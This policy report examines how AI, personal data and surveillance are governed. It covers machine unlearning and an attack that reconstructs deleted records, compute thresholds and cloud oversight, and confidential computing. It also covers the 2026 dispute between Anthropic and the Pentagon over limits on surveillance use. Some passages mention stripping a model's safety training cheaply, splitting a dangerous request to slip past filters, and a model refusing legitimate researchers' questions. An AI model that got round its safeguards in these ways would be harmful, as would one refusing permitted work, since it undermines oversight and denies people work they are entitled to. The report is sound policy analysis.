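Regulators can order a company to destroy a model that it built on improperly obtained data. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022 it imposed a similar order on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant and to stop improving its products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

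Deletion orders are a strong deterrent for a company whose main asset is one model. They work best when the company has the only copy, so they do little about an open-weight model. No such order has yet destroyed a frontier model, and a regulator would hesitate to delete a system that cost billions of dollars when only a small share of its training data is at issue.

Machine unlearning is supposed to avoid this choice by removing the influence of particular records. The only fully reliable method is to retrain without them, which for a frontier model could take weeks on many thousands of chips. A developer can reduce the retraining by splitting the data into, say, twenty parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, so the combined system is usually less capable.

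Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but the information may still be there. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that had been adjusted to remove certain texts while preserving their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge. When the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

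Deletion can even expose the record that somebody wanted to hide. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Martin Bertran and colleagues, who studied this attack on simple models. In ordinary linear regression, deleting one record x changes the parameters θ by

θ_before − θ_after = r × (XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X is the remaining data and r is the old model's error on the deleted record. An attacker who sees both versions of the model knows the left-hand side. If the attacker can estimate XᵀX from similar public data, multiplying by it gives r × x, a scaled copy of the record. Most such models include a constant entry equal to 1 in every record, which reveals r and therefore x itself.

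The attack requires both versions of the model, and a foundation model is far more complicated than a linear regression, so the result doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a deleted record from ChatGPT. But developers do release successive versions of their models, so the result is a reason not to rely on unlearning for records that could endanger someone.

### Data already sold

New limits can't retrieve data that has already been copied or stolen. In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement requiring Gravy Analytics to delete location histories. In January 2025 hackers posted a sample of tens of millions of location points that they said they had stolen from the company. The settlement couldn't bind the hackers or anyone who had copied the sample.

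Personal data goes out of date at different rates. A record of where a phone was last night is soon useless for finding its owner, whereas a home address may stay correct for years. Faces change slowly, and genomes hardly change at all. Limits on collection would therefore gradually reduce the danger from location tracking, but they would do much less to protect people whose biometric data has already leaked.

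### The cost to research and competition

A strict ban on collecting these records would also make some useful research harder. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, epidemiologists used phone locations to study how lockdowns changed people's movements. Lawmakers usually respond with exemptions. The GDPR lets researchers reuse data for new studies under safeguards, and the Justice Department's transfer rule exempts federally funded research and some medical trials. A company could exploit an exemption by calling its product research, so the exemption needs to limit who can receive the data and whether they can pass it on.

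Privacy rules can also strengthen the largest platforms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using about 15% fewer outside companies for advertising, measurement and similar services, and the market for those services had become about 17% more concentrated. Google gained share relative to its competitors. By the end of 2018, the number of outside companies that websites used had recovered.

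A limit on training data could favour large platforms. Meta can use its own apps to ask users for permission to train on their posts, but a new developer that relies on the open web has no comparable way to ask the people who wrote it. The Delete Act gives platforms a similar advantage in advertising by exempting data that companies collect from their own customers. Maryland's rule treats platforms and the brokers who buy from them more equally, because it applies to both.

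## Would controls on computing power and data centres reduce the risk?

Controls on computing power can reduce some risks that limits on personal data do little to reduce, such as a frontier model helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a network. Few companies can train such a model, and they need data centres full of chips, which a government can find. The controls do very little to limit the tracking of people, which takes far less computing power. They are also weaker against platforms that train models in their own data centres than against companies that rent chips, because the platforms have no supplier monitoring what they do.

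### Why compute is easier to control than data

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for regulating AI through compute:

- Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- Sellers can exclude people from it. Anyone can copy a dataset or a finished model, but a chip is a physical object.
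- Officials can count it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.
- Few firms make it. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs at the time, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Google and Meta design some of their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC manufactures those chips as well as Nvidia's. The controls can also exclude ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres.

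Controls on compute weaken as methods improve, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues respond that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators can continue to monitor them. But regulators can't prevent people from eventually reaching older levels of ability. Altering and running a finished model is also much cheaper than training one. In one experiment cited by Sastry and colleagues, researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with $200 and a single GPU.

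### When the developer owns the data centre

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers check who their AI customers are, keep records, report large jobs and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A provider could do much of this without reading a customer's code, because it already records chip use for billing. From those records alone, it could see that a customer renting 24,000 H100s for 120 days had enough computing power for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Power use and traffic between the chips can help the provider judge whether the chips are working on one large job.

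In its own data centres, Meta has no outside supplier to keep records of its computing or cut off its access. Heim and colleagues say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal, but Meta would then be keeping records on itself, and it wouldn't cut off its own access. A government could order Meta to stop a training run, but would first have to know about the run.

The data centres are easy to find, since Meta and Google run some of the largest in the world, but it is harder to know what the chips are being used for. Meta trains GEM, its advertising recommender, on several thousand GPUs, and from outside this training probably looks much like training a language model. An inspector who counted the chips could work out how large a model Meta could train, but not which models it had trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three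 jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

Governments have some leverage over platforms through the supply of new chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling the latest generation only to companies that take part in a regulatory scheme. That could work on Meta, which needs new chips to keep up with its rivals, but only slowly, because Meta could keep using the chips it already has.

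### What compute thresholds require

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so lawmakers use the amount of computing power used to train it as a rough guide. Developers who exceed a set amount, called a compute threshold, take on legal duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Enforceable from August 2026 |
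| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European figure creates a presumption that a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the European Commission can place the same duties on a smaller model. If the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon catches models well behind the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within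 months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

In both states, the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Meta and Google. New York's legislature cut the state's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent as much as the larger fine on buildings and equipment about every 11 minutes.

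Both state laws cover a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. This applies whether the developer rents or owns its chips, but the state has to rely on what the developer writes.

### Do the thresholds cover recommenders and surveillance models?

These controls almost certainly don't cover today's recommenders, however much compute a company uses to train them. California's threshold applies only to a "foundation model", which SB 53 defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The text of the RAISE amendment published by the New York State Senate uses the same criteria.

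Meta calls GEM a foundation model, and GEM's training data might well count as broad. But GEM predicts how a person will respond to an advertisement, which isn't a general task. The hundreds of smaller models that Meta uses GEM to train also work on advertising.

The EU reaches the same result in a different way. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in the EU AI Act's *Article 51* requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a practical test: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines leave "significant generality" undefined, but they give weather models as an example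 of what is likely to fall outside the definition. A model that only scores posts and advertisements should fall outside for the same reason.

Meta planned for GEM to learn from text and video and eventually to reason before it answers. A model that did this and could also write essays might meet the legal definitions. If a platform used an existing language model to rank posts, the law would still cover that model, because the definitions depend on what a model can do, not how its owner uses it.

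Narrow surveillance models fail the same tests, and they are also far too small. Suppose a face-recognition model needs 25 billion operations to process a photograph, and learning from the photograph takes three times as many. Training on 50 million photographs, 20 times each, would take

3 × 25 × 10^9 × 50 × 10^6 × 20 = 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP

This model's training compute is about 130,000 times below the EU's threshold and 1.3 million times below the American ones. A single H100 could complete the training in just over two days. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover many harmless ones, including student projects.

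Even a model above the threshold can be used for surveillance without triggering the state laws' main duties. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Police use of a frontier model to list everyone at a protest would not fit any of these categories. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

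The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights. The AI Act also regulates some surveillance by its purpose. It classes many uses of face recognition as high-risk, and its rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will cover systems of any size. But the Act exempts military and national security systems from these rules too.

### What Europe requires of recommenders

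The EU regulates feeds mainly through a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has no compute threshold. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must:

- explain in their terms the main factors that decide what users see
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling
- assess every year whether their systems, including recommenders, endanger things such as elections, children or fundamental rights, and reduce the risks they find
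- pay for an independent audit every year
- give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks

Platforms are also banned from targeting advertisements by profiling children or using sensitive data such as a person's health or religion. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue.

The right to a feed without profiling is useful only if people can find that feed and keep it on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made the option hard to reach and that its apps switched back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choice. Even when the option works, the platform may keep the profiled feed as the default, so most people will probably stay with it.

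The DSA addresses manipulation through feeds much better than a compute threshold does, because it makes a company examine how its recommender affects people. It doesn't stop the company from recording behaviour for other purposes, and it isn't designed to test whether a model could help with weapons.

### Do thresholds look at the wrong danger?

Khlaaf and colleagues think the emphasis on compute has distracted governments from the military AI already in use. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

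1. Governments chose compute thresholds mainly because they feared that large general models would help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
2. More compute doesn't reliably produce more dangerous abilities, and developers have matched some large models with much less of it.
3. Armed forces can build narrow models that do a particular job better than a general one.
4. For finding and tracking people, what matters most is the personal data a system learns from or receives.
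5. Compute thresholds therefore miss the systems that already help armies choose targets.

They would rather control data, for example by widening the export rules that already cover some military information to include data for AI surveillance and targeting.

Supporters of thresholds treat compute as a rough measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before it passed SB 53, calls thresholds imperfect because they draw a sharp line where most risks rise gradually, but accepts them as a practical compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes them as a useful "pre-screen" for models that might be highly capable. Models above the threshold then get closer examination, and smaller developers avoid the paperwork. Sastry and colleagues, who support compute controls, accept that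 specialised military AI may need other measures.

The two sides are mostly talking about different harms.

| Harm | Does a threshold help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A general model helps with weapons or hacking | Yes, at the frontier | Few companies can train the most capable models |
| AI escapes its operator's control | Yes, at the frontier | The ability would probably appear first in the most capable models |
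| A specialised biological model helps design a pathogen | Not much | Such a model can need far less compute |
| Identifying and targeting people | Hardly at all | The data matters more, and the models can be small |
| Mass persuasion | Partly | Larger models persuade better, but developers can also train small ones to persuade |

Khlaaf and colleagues are right about surveillance, but they go too far in calling the link between compute and ability false. In the political experiments with almost 77,000 people, ten times as much training compute made models 1.6 points more persuasive. Khlaaf and colleagues have a stronger point about imitation, since the researchers who ran those experiments also made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

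The biology row shows that a single threshold can fail to cover the danger it was meant to address. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 therefore set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the EU nor the two states have an equivalent threshold.

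Thresholds also count only the computation used to train a model. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing regime attaches duties to inference, the computation used to run one. A second threshold for inference would not easily fix this, because writing a personal message to each of a billion people might take only about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American training threshold.

### Checks on customers, chips and developers

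Biden's order would also have made American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when Trump revoked the order. In May 2025 the department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence to let Chinese companies train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, which gives the providers a reason to check such customers.

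Customer checks could stop a front company from renting a cluster under a false name. They don't cover a platform such as Meta using its own cluster, because there is no customer to check. One part of Biden's order required companies that owned their chips to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed. Meta's cluster of 129,000 would have qualified if officials had counted its five buildings as one data centre. Reviving that rule would do more to monitor platforms than any customer check, though the government would learn only where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

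Export rules mostly affect foreign platforms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes it harder for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to build large clusters. But the US government has changed the rules several times, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, case by case. Chinese companies can also try to smuggle chips or rent them in other countries.

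A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send a chip a message that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server that sent the message. This could expose smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing, so it wouldn't help with a platform using its own chips in the right country.

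Outside audits suit platforms better, because an auditor can examine training records and test a model no matter who owns the data centre. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators were involved. New York also dropped its audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The EU makes Meta pay for a yearly audit of its feeds, but in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice, which calls for outside evaluation in many cases.

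### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing means processing data in hardware that keeps it hidden even from the machine's operator and can prove which software is running. Apple has used a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In 2025 WhatsApp announced a similar system, Private Processing, for tasks such as summarising unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, and processing them on an ordinary AI server would have made them readable to Meta.

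The two systems differ in detail, but a request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The phone obtains a signed statement from the server's hardware. It contains a fingerprint of the server's software and a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this server can open.
2. The phone looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
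3. The phone encrypts the request with the server's key. An outside company passes it on, so that the operator doesn't see the phone's internet address.
4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
5. The server deletes the request and the answer.

The proof in the first step has the form

proof = Sign(secret key in the chip, H(software) + public key)

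where H is a function that turns the whole program into a short code. Changing a single character of the program changes the code completely, so the operator can't secretly add a line that saves every message. Apple also publishes its software so that researchers can look for such a line before an attacker finds a weakness.

If the system works, the company's staff can't read requests, add them to advertising profiles or train models on them. Hackers and governments can't obtain old requests either, because the server doesn't keep them. This protects people more reliably than a privacy policy, and it matters most for assistants that read private messages.

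#### What users still have to trust

Users still depend on the maker of the hardware. Apple both designs the chips and runs the service, while WhatsApp relies on other companies' processors. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD confidential-computing systems. An attacker with those keys can forge the proof. A platform has physical access to all its own servers. The outside relay makes it harder to send one person's requests to a tampered machine, but a determined operator could tamper with many machines.

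Users also have to trust the app on their phone, which can read the messages before it encrypts them. The technology protects only the request, so Meta can still record whom somebody contacts on WhatsApp and when. Those records may be more useful for tracking than a summary of a group chat.

Proof that a server is running the approved software doesn't show that the software is harmless. If the company approves a model that flatters vulnerable people, the server will run that model. The log would at least make a sudden change easier to spot. If the fingerprint covers the model's standing instructions, nobody could rewrite them unnoticed, as someone did with Grok's in May 2025.

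#### Could it hide misuse?

Yes, because an operator that can't read requests can't investigate them. OpenAI found and banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to work on surveillance software, which would be very hard with a system that hides both the content and the sender. A filter inside the protected server could refuse a dangerous request, but it couldn't alert a human investigator without weakening the privacy promise, or easily detect one dangerous question split into 50 harmless ones. Losing this oversight matters little for message summaries, but it would matter much more for a frontier model that can find security flaws. Such a system would also make it harder for a supplier to enforce a contract that forbids surveillance, since the supplier couldn't see what its customer was doing.

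Confidential computing hides a customer's data and model from the cloud provider. The provider can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate whether a training run has passed a threshold.

Heim and colleagues explain that a developer could also use the same hardware to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or had left a particular dataset out of training, without handing over the model or the data. This could help regulators check platforms that own their data centres, because the proof would come from the hardware rather than a supplier. But when they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in real services, and work on checking training runs was at an even earlier stage. The regulator would also need to know that the developer hadn't trained another model on chips it hadn't disclosed.

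## Can AI and cloud suppliers refuse surveillance uses?

Suppliers can bar customers from using their products for surveillance, but a government can usually buy something similar elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted phone calls. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The department turned to Anthropic's rivals and tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with the company.

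### How a supplier enforces a refusal

A supplier can forbid a use in its contract, train a model to decline it, monitor for it, or close the customer's account. A contract term has little force if the supplier can't tell when the customer breaks it. Training works even without monitoring, but customers can easily get around it when the task looks ordinary. For example, a model might refuse to list a government's critics but agree to sort a table of phones by where each one is at night.

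Anthropic could do very little to enforce its rules in classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see those scores or the department's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model that the department has installed. Anthropic therefore had no way to check whether the department was keeping its promise to follow the ban on mass surveillance.

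### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but insisted on keeping two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

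Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

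Data that the government buys was reportedly one of the last points of disagreement. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said agencies could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. He told staff in a memo, which The Information published, that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", though this is only Anthropic's account of the offer.

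The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. It and Anthropic could both have been sincere, because they seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Agencies consider it lawful to buy location records and analyse them in bulk, so the department could keep a promise to obey the law and still do what Anthropic feared.

### The supply-chain designations

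On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

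Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

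In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On the day the company received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The defence contract was worth up to $100 million a year to Anthropic, only about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annual revenue it was then reporting, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 if the wider ban stood, a threat that might have made a smaller supplier give in.

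### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because appeals under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the district court in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| Question | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
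|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be the source of the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Did the department's procedural failures matter? | Yes | No, they made no difference to the outcome |
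| Result | Struck down the designation and Hegseth's wider ban | Let the department keep Anthropic out of its supply chain |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse some tasks can be a risk even if its motives are good. The dissenting judge thought Section 4713 required malicious intent too.

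By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also generally deferred to the government on national security.

The judges also read some of the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a planned operation would break its terms. Lin had noted that the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had worked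 to fix the problem. About the operation, she found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had "questioned" the use of Claude, and that Amodei had told the department the company didn't object.

The constitutional question was much the same in both cases, so the different laws can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin thought the public denunciations by Trump and Hegseth showed that they wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court thought the department would exclude any supplier that refused a term it considered essential. The appeals court's explanation fits the months of negotiation over that term, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed that ban.

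### What has happened since

A spokesperson for the department told MeriTalk after the September ruling that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael was a little less definite when he was asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said the Pentagon wasn't using it for "war activities" or supply-chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to defence.

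On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a prediction on, and the court had not announced a decision.

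### Who should decide what is acceptable?

Anthropic argues that obeying the law isn't a sufficient limit when the law is out of date. Until recently, an agency that bought location data on a million people needed many analysts to interpret it, and the cost of hiring them protected most people's privacy in practice. Software can now do that work, so the protection has largely gone, and Congress hasn't replaced it. On this view, a company that knows its product makes such surveillance possible can reasonably decline to sell it for that purpose.

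The department argues that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations go ahead, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The department also feared that a supplier's rules might interrupt an operation already under way. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for that call. Government lawyers added that models are too large and opaque for the department to test like hardware, so it might discover a refusal only when lives were at stake.

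Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump.

The department's argument is much stronger for weapons and battlefield decisions, where a delay of seconds can kill people, than for bulk analysis of Americans' data. An analyst who can't use Claude to search a year of purchased location records usually has time to use another tool or ask a court for permission. But the department wanted a single rule for both, which may be why it wouldn't accept the surveillance exception alone.

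Neither ruling gives suppliers a secure right to limit how the government uses their products. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism but said the department could choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that her ruling left open whether a company's limits on its technology are protected speech. A company that refuses quietly might therefore have less protection than one that complains in public.

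### OpenAI's contract with the department

OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said its contract limited surveillance. The wording it published on 28 February 2026 required intelligence work to comply with existing law and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this wording might still let the department analyse purchased data. The department's own intelligence rules count information the public can buy as publicly available, so the department could argue that it isn't private.

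On 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stronger contract wording barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially acquired personal information. Altman also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, couldn't use the system without a further change to the contract.

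The published wording on purchased data seems to give OpenAI much of what Anthropic reportedly failed to get. However, the department could use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" to excuse tracking that it calls a side effect of another task. The ban also applies "consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as allowing whatever the law allows. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether another clause settles these points.

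OpenAI said it could enforce its limits better than a contract alone would, by running the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keeping control of its safety filters, and involving staff with security clearance. Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in his memo to staff, though he was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company. The arrangement could give OpenAI a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, provided OpenAI's staff can see enough of the classified work to recognise it.

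### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had reportedly been running since 2022. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had "ceased and disabled" certain services, including some storage and AI, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

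Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for "mass surveillance of civilians" in any country. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and didn't read the customer's files. This supports Heim and colleagues' point that a cloud provider can learn a good deal from billing data. But a provider can't tell from storage records alone whether a customer is keeping phone calls or satellite pictures, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself.

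Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article but about three years after the system reportedly went into use. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's withdrawal therefore caused inconvenience and bad publicity, but there is no evidence that it ended the surveillance.

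| | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's amended contract | Microsoft's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Mass surveillance of Americans | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance of civilians |
| Purchased data | Reportedly a point of dispute | Included by name | Not mentioned |
| Foreigners abroad | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| How the supplier could detect a breach | Almost no means in classified systems | Its own filters and cleared staff | Billing and business records, press reports |

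### Where refusals fall short

"Mass domestic surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. If an agency asked a model to name everyone whose phone was at a protest of 2,000 people, the agency could call this an investigation of one event, while the protesters would probably call it mass surveillance. A search for one suspect can also involve scanning the records of millions of people. A contract would be easier to enforce if it set a numerical limit, such as a ban on analyzing more than 100 Americans' location histories without a court order. The Justice Department's rule on foreign data transfers already uses device counts in a similar way.

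Purchased data can fall outside a contract's ban even when the contract mentions such data. OpenAI's wording refers to "personal or identifiable" information, and an agency might claim that a location history labelled only with an advertising code is neither. But AI agents can often work out the person's name from such a history.

The American exceptions give people outside the United States almost no protection. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms already allowed defence customers to analyse foreign intelligence. If an American agency had used Claude to analyse Palestinians' phone calls, the ban on mass surveillance of Americans wouldn't have prevented it. Microsoft's rule protects people outside the United States better, but it depends on the company finding out about the surveillance and being willing to lose a customer.

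A government can also make it hard for a supplier to leave. In February Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude, then ordered the company to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department looked for a replacement. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC. In April news organisations reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model for finding security flaws. No public evidence shows that either use involved surveillance of Americans, but outsiders couldn't have found out if it had.

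Replacement by rivals is the biggest weakness. By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on its classified systems, including Google and xAI. If a government can choose from nine suppliers, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is

0.8⁹ ≈ 13%

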